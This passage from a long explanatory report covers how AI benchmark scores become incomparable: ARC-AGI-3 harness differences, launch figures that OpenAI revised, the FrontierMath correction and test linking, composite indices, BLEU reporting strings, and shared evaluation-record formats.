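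OpenAI recommends using the developer's settings because these best match how people use its models in ChatGPT and Codex. Critics call this an unfair advantage. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers, while The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says it uses documented features that any developer can call. These descriptions can both be true, because any customer can switch the features on for an OpenAI model, but Anthropic cannot attach them to Claude and would have to supply its own. Live Science also reports a complaint that Astra's scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation. As ARC Prize describes it, the adapter changes what the model remembers, which is different from tuning the prompt to the games.

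The stronger objection is that "Provider Adapter" refers to a different procedure for each developer. A developer can change how its service stores or summarises a conversation, and outsiders can't inspect the private reasoning that it keeps. Comparing two adapter scores would then mean comparing two products, including their memory systems. That would suit a customer choosing between the products, but it wouldn't suit a researcher who wants to know which model reasons better.

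The adapter is the better guide to whether a system has an ability, because a high score with general-purpose settings shows that the system can solve the games, whichever company wrote the settings. A low score under Standard doesn't show that the model can't solve them, as Sol's tripled score showed, but Standard is a reasonable first attempt at ranking models. This distinction between testing for an ability and ranking models also matters in official advice on when to hold prompts constant. ARC Prize has said that it will report both scores from now on and label each one.

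### How 99.9% came to stand beside 7.8%

The scores were quoted without their labels. On launch day, 3 September, OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Many reports compared this with Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's figure came from the adapter and Sol's from the official harness of July. Astra's score is nearly 13 times as high as Sol's in that comparison, but 8 times as high when Standard is used for both. The change of harness accounts for 37.2 points of the apparent 92.1-point rise.

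The Next Web later admitted that it had published the mismatched pair itself. Its article *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* also quoted ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, as saying that Astra had effectively reached human parity, but did not mention the harness. His statement was based on an adapter run at max effort, in which Astra used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. Reporters could have avoided the mistake, since ARC Prize published both scores that day. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, gave both scores and explained the difference.

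The headline of The Next Web's correction goes too far the other way by crediting the harness and not the model. Sol had the same kind of memory in OpenAI's July experiment and still scored only 38.3%. That score was on the public games, so it isn't directly comparable to Astra's 99.9%, but a gap of more than 60 points is hard to explain unless Astra is a much better model.

Mixing the two sets of games causes a similar error. Noqta compared Sol's official 7.8%, from the semi-private games, with the 38.3% that OpenAI obtained on the public ones. This makes it look as if the two settings raised the score almost fivefold. On the public games alone, they roughly tripled it, from 13.3% with the official harness to 38.3%. There is also no agreed way to convert scores from one set to the other. The launch paper describes the public games as easier, which fits Sol's higher official-harness score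 on them. In its November policy, however, ARC Prize describes the public games as harder and expects lower scores on them.

### Launch figures that changed after publication

Several other numbers in OpenAI's announcement changed within hours. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the page, and The Next Web summarised the findings. These are some of the changes:

| Figure | Earlier version | Changed to | Later |
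|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, ARC-AGI-3 | 98.6% (draft for the press) | 99.9% | no further change reported |
| Claude Fable 5.1, FrontierMath | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, FrontierMath | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ExploitBench | 5.5% | 11.5% | OpenAI considering a reversal |

In ARC Prize's table, the model scored 98.6% with the adapter at max effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI appears to have changed its ARC-AGI-3 figure by replacing one run with a slightly better one. The Next Web gives the published figure as 99.99%. Choosing the best of six runs raises a model's score slightly, but on this test the choice of harness made far more difference.

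The FrontierMath changes are harder to explain. Astra's score on this set of difficult mathematics problems stayed at 97.6%, but changes in the score reported for Anthropic's model widened Astra's lead from 9.8 points to 19.6 in under three hours, then reduced it to 14.6. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, depending on the version of the model, the scaffold and the run. The competitor's score fell by almost ten points, which is more than that. Sol's higher ExploitBench score came from a level of reasoning that OpenAI does not sell.

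Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford used the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning evaluations under different conditions until the score improves. Not all of the changes fit that description, because the change to ExploitBench helped Astra's predecessor and two of Anthropic's scores on a medical test went up. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI considered late changes normal, since developers are still settling the model version, harness and grading in the last hours before a launch. He suggested that companies should have to explain what changed whenever they revise a published figure. METR already does this, but readers of OpenAI's announcement had to rely on a journalist with archived copies to learn what had changed.

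## FrontierMath and the composite indices: joining scores when the test changes

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of the test. Four months earlier, a Google system called the AI co-mathematician had scored 48% on Tier 4. Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, corrected the test between the two results, so the difference between them may not be due to progress alone.

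### The correction of June 2026

FrontierMath originally had 350 problems, 300 in Tiers 1–3 and 50 in Tier 4. The model can run code while it works, and it submits a short Python function that returns its answer. If the answer key is wrong or the problem is worded incorrectly, a model can therefore score zero on that problem even when its mathematics is good.

Early human reviews had suggested that about one problem in 20 needed correcting, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026). In May 2026 Epoch AI announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and the final figure was 42%. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the new version was released on 12 June, with 135 problems corrected and 12 removed. Of these, 12 of the corrected problems and 7 of the removed ones were in Tier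 4, which left 43 problems in that tier. Two Tier 4 problems are public in each version and don't count towards the scores, so the old scores are out of 48 and the new ones out of 41.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models ranked similarly on the new version but scored higher across the board. These systems have Tier 4 scores on both versions:

| System | Old Tier 4 | New Tier 4 | Rise |
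|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% (6 of 48) | 19.5% (8 of 41) | 7 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 35.4% (17 of 48) | 72.5% (29 of 40) | 37 points |
| AI co-mathematician | 48% (23 of 48) | 75.6% (31 of 41) | 28 points |

GPT-5 Pro's old score is from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and its new one is from LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which copies Epoch AI's data file. The other two systems' scores are less reliable because Digital Applied, a marketing agency, collected them second-hand. The counts for those two systems are calculated from the percentages. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* puts GPT-5.5 at about 75% on the new version.

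On the new version, Astra leads Google's system by 22 points. Comparing Astra's 97.6% on the new version with the Google system's 48% on the old one makes the lead look like almost 50. Even the 22-point lead is approximate, because Google's system got its old score without the computing limits that applied to other models, and it may have had the same advantage on the new version.

The highest possible score on the old test was probably also below 100%. If all 19 faulty Tier 4 problems were private and impossible to pass, no model could have scored above 29 out of 48, or 60%. Google's 48% would then be about 80% of that maximum, close to the system's score after the correction. The real maximum could have been higher, since some of the faulty problems may have been passable.

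The correction alone could account for GPT-5.5's rise from 17 to 29 correct answers only if the model solved all 12 corrected problems and again solved the 17 it had solved before. Luck or different settings may therefore also have contributed.

### What running old models again supplies

When the same model is scored on both versions of a test, any difference between the scores must come from the test, the settings or chance. METR ran old models on its new tasks for this reason. For FrontierMath, Epoch AI added new-version scores for a selection of notable models, according to a post copied in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

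Epoch AI had also made smaller repairs to the old version, which its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists by date. In November 2025 it gave models ten times as many tokens, because they were increasingly running out, and reran some recent, strong ones. In January 2026 it found faults in two Tier 4 problems. One fault was in the grading software, so Epoch AI could regrade the stored answers. This gave GPT-5 Pro credit for one more problem, so one of its two extra successes in the table may date from January.

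The other problem had a faulty statement, so Epoch AI could not tell from stored answers how a model would have done on the corrected version. It gave the corrected problem only to models that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. This was a sensible way to save effort, since weaker models would probably have failed the problem anyway, but it means that models in the same column were not all tested on the same 48 problems.

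### How examiners join two versions of a test

Exam boards have a similar problem. They need new questions each year because candidates may have seen the old ones, but a given result should mean the same thing every year. They can include some of the same questions in both versions, or have some people take both. Either method lets them estimate how much harder or easier the new version is and put all the candidates on one scale.

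The usual tool is *item response theory*, which estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each item together. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use a version with two numbers per item:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here *p* is the chance of a correct answer, θ is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is its *discrimination*, or how sharply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability. When θ equals *b*, that chance is 50%. Hofmann and colleagues fitted this formula to the results of 102 language models and found that many items with low discrimination had wrong labels, so the method can help find faulty questions as well as compare models.

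Only the difference between θ and *b* affects the result, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would leave every prediction unchanged. If two versions share no items and no test-takers, the scores cannot determine how far apart their scales are. A model that scores higher on the new version than another model did on the old one may be better, or the new version may be easier.

In an invented example, model A takes only the old version of a test, model C takes only the new one, and model B takes both. The formula treats each version as one large item with a discrimination of 1 to keep the arithmetic short. The scores in brackets are predictions.

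| Model | Old version | New version | Ability (old version's difficulty = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | (50%) | −1.39 |
| B | 50% | 80% | 0 |
| C | (69%) | 90% | 0.81 |

With a discrimination of 1, changing the difficulty multiplies every model's odds of success by the same factor. B's odds are 1 to 1 on the old version and 4 to 1 on the new one, so the factor is 4. A's odds of 1 to 4 on the old version become 1 to 1 on the new one, a score of 50%. C's odds of 9 to 1 on the new version become 2.25 to 1 on the old one, a score of 69%. C leads A by 40 points on the new version, although their raw scores, which come from different versions, are 70 points apart.

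### Where the link breaks

The adjustment in that example depends on B. Suppose B had seen some of the new questions in training and would otherwise have scored 60%. Its true odds on the new version would then be 1.5 to 1, and the new version would be much harder than it looked. C's predicted score on the old version should then be 86%, not 69%, so the leak to B made C look worse than it is.

Leaks have the opposite effect when the versions are linked by shared questions. If C has seen those questions and A has not, C's scores on them are inflated, and the method overestimates C's ability.

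This could matter for FrontierMath, because the new version keeps most of the old Tier 4 problems. OpenAI funded the test and has access to 28 of the 48 old private problems and their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems, five of them from the withheld 20. A leak would produce the opposite pattern, but eight problems are too few to rule one out, and the result covers only one model.

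A link can also fail because the new version tests a different ability. If it requires more programming and B is good at programming, B's score rises partly for that reason. The method would attribute the whole rise to an easier test and underrate C. With only one shared model, nobody could detect the mistake. A second shared model might reveal it by giving a different factor.

The three systems with scores on both versions of Tier 4 imply different factors. The odds of success rose by a factor of 1.7 for GPT-5 Pro, 3.4 for Google's system and 4.8 for GPT-5.5. With so few problems, chance could explain much of this difference. But this model doesn't suit wrong answer keys anyway, because a wrong key fails every system, however able, whereas a sufficiently able system should solve a problem that is only difficult. Astra's odds on the new version are 40 to 1. Dividing them by any of the three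 factors predicts that it would have scored between 89% and 96% on the old version, where the highest possible score was probably around 60%.

Tier 4 has no equivalent of the published ratio that applied to every resistor when the ohm changed, so the best way to compare an old model with Astra is to run the old model on the corrected problems.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

FrontierMath is now almost too easy for the best models. LLM Reference lists a perfect score for GPT-6.1 Sol in a run that began on 29 September 2026, and a perfect score doesn't show how difficult a test the model could pass. To track progress for longer than any one test remains useful, Epoch AI combines results from different tests into the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which covers 41 tests according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

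Few models have taken all of these tests, and early models have hardly any in common with recent ones. Epoch AI links them through the models that took several tests. If one group of models took tests 1 and 2, and another took tests 2 and 3, it can compare tests 1 and 3 even though nobody took both. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach. The current formula, given in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, has the same form as the one for single questions, but with a whole test in place of an item:

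expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability (its ECI), *D* is the test's difficulty, and α is the test's slope. The tests WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI, so a gain of ten percentage points does not represent the same gain in capability on both tests.

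Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once and gives each capability a 90% interval. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, the range where tests best distinguish between models. The formula does not use release dates or computing power.

The unit is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and these two values determine the rest of the scale. They have no margin of error because Epoch AI fixed them, just as a physical standard that defines its own unit has no error in that unit. If later results showed that GPT-5 was weaker than people had thought, it would stay at 150 and the other models' values would shift instead.

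### Why old ECI values move

A model's ECI can change even if no one retests the model. Suppose a model scores 60% on a test with a slope of 0.1 and an estimated difficulty of 150. From that test alone, its ECI would be about 154. Later, other models do worse on the test than their other results predict, so Epoch AI raises the estimated difficulty to 152. The same 60% now implies an ECI of about 156. Every model in the index has at least four usable scores, so revising one test would usually move a model's ECI by less than these two points. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes such shifts as slight and warns that Epoch AI may also replace the two fixed models one day.

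Epoch AI's ECI scores for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each fell by one point in September 2026, from 167 and 165 early in the month to 166 and 164 in *AI in math* by 16 September. The gap between them stayed the same. New results for the two models may have caused part of the change, and rounding could make it look larger or smaller than it was. When the index began, five ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon, so one point would be a horizon about 15% longer. A one-point change hardly matters when comparing Astra with GPT-5, which is 16 points below it, but matters more when comparing two models that are two points apart.

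The revised values are usually better estimates because they use more data. But a reader who takes Astra's 167 from an early article and compares it with a rival's value from December is mixing two editions of the scale. It is safer to take both values from the same edition and record its date.

A more serious objection to the index is that one number may not describe a model's ability. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics and software engineering. Astra leads in mathematics with 170 but trails Fable 5.1 in software engineering, 164 to 167. If the 41 tests included more programming and less mathematics, Fable 5.1 might lead overall. Hofmann and colleagues also got worse results when they fitted a single ability across six tests than when they fitted a separate ability for each. This doesn't refute the ECI, because they were following models through training rather than ranking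 finished ones, but it suggests that a single scale loses information that a buyer with a particular use in mind would want.

### An index that replaces its tests

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, takes a simpler approach with its Intelligence Index. It runs a fixed list of tests and publishes a weighted average of the scores. When the tests become too easy or too well known, it changes the list and gives the index a new version number.

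GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, just as the list was changing. The Next Web reported that Astra scored 61, the same as GPT-5.6 Sol and five points behind Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis released version 4.2 of the index the next day. In version 4.3, a few days later, Astra and Fable 5.1 both scored 53.

| Model | Before version 4.2 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 |
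| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | −8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 |

Both reports are correct, because Astra was five points behind on one set of tests and level on another. The two OpenAI models had equal scores on the old tests and were six points apart on the new ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported this gain near the top of its account of Astra on 9 September. Because the gaps between models changed, adding a constant to the old scores would not reproduce the new ones.

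Because the index is a weighted average, the effect of replacing one test is easy to calculate:

change in A's lead over B = weight × (A's lead on the new test − A's lead on the old test)

A test weighted at 10% would have to swing by 50 points to move the lead by five, so replacing one test is unlikely to explain Astra's gain on Fable 5.1.

Artificial Analysis (2026) added two tests of office work in version 4.2. In one, GDP.pdf, models answer professional questions about long documents and get credit only if they satisfy every criterion. Astra scored 33.2% and Fable 5.1 scored 26.2%. This gap helped Astra, but it moved the lead by less than half a point if the test already had its version 5.0 weight of 5%. The other test, AA-Briefcase, has three times that weight in version 5.0 and could have mattered more. The Next Web mentions a gain for Astra in long-running office work, which may refer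 to AA-Briefcase.

The Code, a newsletter whose archive has a copy of the version 4.3 announcement, lists two further changes. Artificial Analysis dropped a test of customer support at a bank, on which Astra had done worse than Sol according to The Next Web. Its replacement is AutomationBench-AA, in which agents carry out 657 business tasks in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail and Slack. Artificial Analysis also upgraded Terminal-Bench, which tests agents at a command line, to version 4.0. The new version has different time limits, instructions and checks, and Artificial Analysis now runs it with mini-SWE-agent, the simple scaffold from the SWE-bench team, instead of Terminus 2. A change in a model's Terminal-Bench score could therefore come from the tasks or the scaffold.

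The totals don't show how much each of these changes contributed. To find out, someone would need both models' scores on every test and the weights in both versions, and could then replace one test at a time.

By late October the index had reached version 5.0. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro, a harder revision of MMLU, are among the retired tests. AA-Briefcase's score is unusual for such an average because it comes partly from comparing models' work in pairs, as chess ratings come from games between players. Epoch AI leaves tests with such ratings out of the ECI because the ECI's formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

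The company's approach has a practical advantage over Epoch AI's. Within a version, a model's score doesn't depend on an estimate of each test's difficulty, and anyone with the component scores can check most of the arithmetic. But scores from different versions can't be compared directly. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 60 on version 4.1 in June, and the same model has 50 on version 4.3. A chart that joined the two without marking the change would make the model appear to get worse when it hadn't changed. Epoch AI keeps a continuous scale and allows past values to change, which suits questions about progress over several years. One version of the Artificial Analysis index is adequate for choosing between current models if its tests resemble the buyer's intended work.

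### These questions, or questions like them

Artificial Analysis changes its tests on the assumption that people care about more than the particular questions in any one list. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) examine that assumption statistically in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by NIST, the American standards agency. They distinguish two quantities that evaluators often report as one. *Benchmark accuracy* is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in a test. *Generalized accuracy* is how well it would do on all the similar questions the test could have included.

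Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy may have the same best estimate, but their uncertainty differs. In the variance formula at the start of this account, only the first term, for chance variation in a model's answers to the same question, applies to benchmark accuracy, while both terms apply to generalized accuracy. In the invented example there, asking each of the 200 questions ten times instead of once cuts the standard error for benchmark accuracy by about two thirds, from 2.2 points to 0.7, but for generalized accuracy by only about a fifth.

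Keller and colleagues tested their methods on simulated data and on 22 leading language models. The benchmarks were GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a short multilingual version of MMLU). They compared simple averages with a *generalized linear mixed model*, which estimates the language models' abilities and the questions' difficulties together and is closely related to the item-response formula.

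According to NIST's *New Report*, the usual standard error, calculated from the spread of the question scores, is valid for generalized accuracy but too large for benchmark accuracy. The statistical model gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy with narrower margins, but it required more assumptions. On GPQA Diamond, some pairs of models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. One model is then reliably better at the 198 questions in the test, but the results don't establish that it is better at questions of that type in general.

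The method also distinguishes between tests with similar average scores. The models in one group scored about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, they were more consistent when given the same question again, but their performance varied more between questions. Repeating questions would therefore improve precision more for the logic score, and adding questions would improve it more for the table score. On GPQA Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. An evaluator who used those labels to match a new version to the old one could easily get its difficulty for models wrong.

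The same distinction applies to Tier 4, where Digital Applied describes Claude Fable 5 as clearly ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro, with 87.8% against 78.0%. On 41 problems, that is 36 solved against 32. Fable 5 solved more of these problems in these runs, but a four-problem difference is weak evidence that it is better at research mathematics in general. The quoted margins of 5.2 and 6.5 points give the 9.8-point difference a standard error of about 8 points, or probably somewhat less because both models faced the same problems.

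Generalized accuracy can be used to compare versions of a test only if both contain the same kind of question. Someone has to judge whether they do, because it can't be determined from the scores. A corrected Tier 4 problem is arguably the one its author meant to ask, so it is reasonable to treat the two versions of FrontierMath as having the same measurand. But replacing a bank's customer support desk with 657 office workflows changes the measurand.

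## BLEU and shared evaluation records: writing the procedure down with the score

Linking is meant to make scores comparable again after a test changes. Evaluators can also keep using different procedures but describe the procedure alongside each score, so that readers know which scores they can compare. Machine translation researchers began doing this in 2018, after 16 years of relying on BLEU scores that they calculated in different ways.

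### How BLEU marks a translation

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, objected that human evaluations of translations could take months and used labour that nobody could reuse. They proposed an automatic score that compares a system's output with a professional translation, called the reference. Software counts the *n-grams* in the output, which are runs of *n* consecutive words, and works out what share of them also occur in the reference. Papineni (2002) explains that matching single words shows whether the translation has the right content, and matching longer runs shows whether it is fluent. *TensorBLEU* (2025) gives the formula, which for runs of up to four words is

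BLEU = BP × exp(*w*₁ ln *p*₁ + *w*₂ ln *p*₂ + *w*₃ ln *p*₃ + *w*₄ ln *p*₄)

Here *p*₁ is the share of single words that match, *p*₂ the share of pairs, and so on. The weights *w* are usually ¼ each, which makes the second factor the geometric mean of the four shares. A word counts at most as many times as it occurs in the reference, so a system can't raise its score by repeating "the". BP is the *brevity penalty*, which keeps a system from scoring well by outputting only a few words that are likely to match. It equals 1 unless the output is shorter than the reference, in which case it is e^(1 − *r*/*c*), where *r* is the length of the reference and *c* that of the output. People usually multiply the result by 100.

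The formula doesn't specify what counts as a word. Software might treat "Hamburg," as one token or split off the comma as a second one, and this affects the lengths and all four shares. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) gives an example with glosses, which are written labels for signs:

- Reference: `VIEL1A FAMILIE1* JUNG1 FAMILIE1 GERN1* IN1* HAMBURG1* STADT2* WOHNUNG2B* FAMILIE1`
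- Output: `VIEL1B JUNG1 LEBEN1 GERN1* HAMBURG1* STADT2* $INDEX1`

A common tokeniser splits off each asterisk, and also the dollar sign, as a separate token:

| | Labels kept whole | Symbols split off |
|---|---|---|
| Length of output and reference | 7 and 10 | 11 and 16 |
| Single tokens that match | 4 of 7 | 7 of 11 |
| Pairs that match | 1 of 6 | 5 of 10 |
| Runs of three that match | 0 of 5 (counted as 10%) | 3 of 9 |
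| Runs of four that match | 0 of 4 (counted as 6.25%) | 2 of 8 |
| Brevity penalty | 0.651 | 0.635 |
| BLEU | 10.2 | 25.6 |

A share of zero would make the whole score zero, so the software substitutes a small value, a step called smoothing. The first score is then 0.651 × (0.571 × 0.167 × 0.1 × 0.0625)^¼, or 0.102. Splitting off the symbols makes the score two and a half times as high because the asterisks then match one another. Ordinary sentences contain fewer such symbols, so the effect on a normal test is much smaller.

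### A version string for every score

In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) took one system's output for 12 language pairs from the 2017 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) and computed BLEU scores after preparing the text in several common ways. The scores for identical translations differed by about 1 point on average and by up to 1.8, which is more than many papers claimed as an improvement.

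The 1.8-point difference came from German-to-English translations, which scored 31.2 with a popular tokeniser that researchers ran themselves and 33.0 with the one built into WMT's scoring script. Ignoring capital letters as well raised the score to 34.2. For English to Russian, however, WMT's tokeniser lowered the score from 33.3 to 32.0, so no fixed correction would convert one kind of score into the other. The number of reference translations also affects the score. One system's English–Finnish score rose from 22.04 to 25.25 when the software compared its output with two references instead of one.

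Readers often could not tell which settings a paper had used. Post checked seven influential papers and could not determine the settings for four of them, including the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Even the name of the test could be ambiguous, because WMT's 2014 English–German test exists in versions with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences, and many researchers did not specify which one they had used.

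Post released a program called SacreBLEU, which downloads and tokenises the reference translations itself, so users never handle them. With each score it prints a string of abbreviated settings. In Post's example, `c.mixed` means the program kept capital letters, `#.1` that it used one reference, and `tok.13a` that it applied WMT's 13a tokeniser. The string also gives the language pair, the type of smoothing, the test (here the shorter version of the 2014 one) and the program's version number. In the gloss example, the strings for the two scores would differ only in the part that names the tokeniser.

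Post would have preferred everyone to use WMT's settings. He pointed to researchers in parsing, the grammatical analysis of sentences, who had been able to compare scores for decades because they all used one program with one settings file. But a single default doesn't suit every kind of text. SacreBLEU's default splits the symbols from the glosses, and the 2022 paper recommends switching it off for glosses. Researchers can disclose that change by reporting the string.

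### Three years later

*Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (Marie, Fujita and Rubino, 2021) examined 769 papers from 2010 to 2020 that compared translation systems. Almost all of them (98.8%) used BLEU. Few papers before 2015 copied scores from earlier papers for comparison, but nearly 40% did in 2019 and 2020. SacreBLEU was becoming more popular, but some researchers compared its scores with those from other programs, and many left out the string that records how the score was computed.

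Marie and colleagues took one system's Chinese–English translations and changed only how they prepared the text for scoring. The BLEU score rose from 36.6 to 39.5. The top five systems in that year's competition were only one point apart, so a researcher who copied their scores for comparison could have outscored all of them by tokenising differently.

Matching strings make two BLEU scores comparable, but they describe only the scoring. Marie and colleagues also trained several versions of an English–German system. One version scored 30.9, and another scored 26.6 because they had removed more of the long sentences from its training data. Researchers seldom report this step. In 2019 and 2020, 38.5% of papers claimed that a method was better after comparing systems that had not used the same data. Even when the strings match, such a comparison can show which system scored higher but not whether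 the method was the reason.

### A common format for language-model results

SacreBLEU can report its settings because one program does all the scoring. Scores for language models come from many programs, leaderboards and papers, each with its own way of presenting results. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) offers a common format and a public database for these results. According to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, the project grew out of a 2024 workshop, and its leaders include researchers at IBM, Hugging Face and the Technical University of Munich.

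Each evaluation run gets its own record, with five groups of fields:

| Group | Contents |
|---|---|
| Source | Who ran the evaluation, whether they developed the model, and whether the result comes from a run or from a published document |
| Model | The model's name and the service or software that ran it |
| Settings | Temperature, length limit, number of samples and similar choices |
| Results | The score, its uncertainty, the exact metric, and whether higher or lower is better |
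| Individual items (optional) | Each question, the model's answer and its mark |

Contributors can leave most fields empty, and the format marks a missing setting as missing instead of filling in a default. Converters automatically translate results from HELM, Inspect and the lm-evaluation-harness, three widely used programs. Volunteers have added converters for leaderboards, including those of ARC Prize, Artificial Analysis and SWE-bench Verified.

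By 4 May 2026 the database held over 200,000 results in 31 source formats. Batzner and colleagues count 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The number of distinct models must be smaller, because their list of the most tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", with about 600 runs each.

The database keeps conflicting results, and its maintainers do not decide which of two valid runs is right. LLaMA-65B's conflicting MMLU scores can each have a record that lists the harness, so a reader can find the cause without the investigation that Hugging Face had to do in 2023. Nobody can overwrite a record, so a correction gets a new record linked to the old one.

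Naming the exact metric prevents mistakes like those with BLEU. *Perplexity*, for instance, measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Some programs average the errors over tokens and others over words. For Llama-2-7B, the same total error on the same text gives 5.47 when averaged over tokens and 8.79 when averaged over words, and papers may call either figure "perplexity".

The database also makes it easier to notice when a scaffold favours one model. These results are from CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research:

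| Scaffold | Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 51.1% | 42.2% |
| Claude Code | 42.2% | 77.8% |

Opus 4.1 leads by 8.9 points with one scaffold and trails by 35.6 with the other, so the ranking reverses as it did in the invented example at the start of this account. The test has only 45 tasks, so the 8.9-point lead is a difference of four tasks and may be due to chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the 44.5-point swing between the scaffolds.

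### Evaluation Cards: flagging what is missing

A database record is hard going for someone who only wants to know whether to trust a score. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, describe a website that combines Every Eval Ever's records with information about the tests and models, and adds warnings. To decide what evaluators should report, they reviewed 52 papers, from which they extracted 730 recommendations. They also interviewed evaluators, engineers and people who work on policy. (The paper's abstract gives 10 interviews and 101,843 results in the database, while its main text gives 12 and 101,955.)

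The site first works out which names refer to the same model, and traces each score to a particular test, subset and metric. A claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on "MATH", for example, turns out to concern a set called MATH-500, as run by Artificial Analysis. The site then calculates four signals:

| Signal | What the site checks |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Does the record give the temperature and length limit, and for agents also the harness, plan and limits? |
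| Reporting completeness | How many of 28 fields of documentation does the test have? |
| Provenance | Did the developer or an outsider report the score, and what risks does the test carry? |
| Score comparability | Do scores for the same model and metric differ by more than 5% between set-ups or reporters, and which settings differ? |

The site shows researchers which settings differ but gives no grades. Other readers get a plain sentence, such as a warning that nobody has documented how the model was prompted.

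Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric lacked at least one of the settings needed for the reproducibility signal. The temperature was missing from 93.9%. For tests of agents, the plan and limits were always missing. The typical test had 10.7% of the documentation they looked for. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported results for a model on the same test, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average and the developers' contained none.

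These figures show what has reached the database, which may be less than what evaluators published. For example, a developer may have described its settings in a PDF that no converter reads, in which case the settings are still missing for anyone who uses the database.

Only 1.8% of model-test pairs had scores from more than one party, so usually there was nothing to compare. In 181 cases, several organisations had scored the same model with the same metric, and in 94 of these their scores differed by more than 5%. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the comparability signal uses the same threshold for every test and does not account for sampling error. Two runs of GPQA Diamond could easily differ by that much. On a test as long as MMLU, a gap of 2 points is probably real, but the site would not flag it.

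### Settings that nobody recorded

Batzner and colleagues tested how much a record can explain by rerunning three older models on 14 of HELM's tests and comparing the marks item by item with HELM's published ones. On one test, which asks whether two shop listings describe the same product, they could not compare any items. Both runs used the same recipe and random seed and numbered their 1,000 items in the same way, but a newer version of a data-handling library had put the rows in a different order, so the seed selected a different 1,000 items. The format gives each item a code calculated from its question and answer, and none of the codes matched. Matching the items by number would have compared answers to different questions.

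In another test, the records showed that there was a problem but not what caused it. HELM's published answers from the model Pythia were blank and scored zero, while the rerun produced text and scored some points. HELM's original files showed that each answer had begun with a line break. The software was set to stop at line breaks, so it had deleted the whole answer. The files also indicated that HELM had run the model through a different service from the rerun's. The converted record did not name that service, and nobody could have identified it without HELM's own files and code.

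Even complete records would not guarantee identical results. If a model has a probability *p* of answering an item correctly, two independent runs agree on that item with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². For *p* = 0.9, this is 82%. On a test of factual knowledge that used a high temperature, the marks agreed for about 92% of the items, as expected from chance.

The more common problem is missing information. In the database, 98% of results don't identify the service that ran the model, and developers can keep withholding such details. Batzner told IBM Research that reporting practices change once a community sets a new standard, and that small developers in particular may gain from publishing more. The history of SacreBLEU partly supports him. Its use grew after 2018, but two years later many researchers still left out a string that the program printed for them. A developer that keeps its settings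 secret has less reason to cooperate than those researchers had. Readers can at least see from the format which details are missing.

### Publishing the answer to every item

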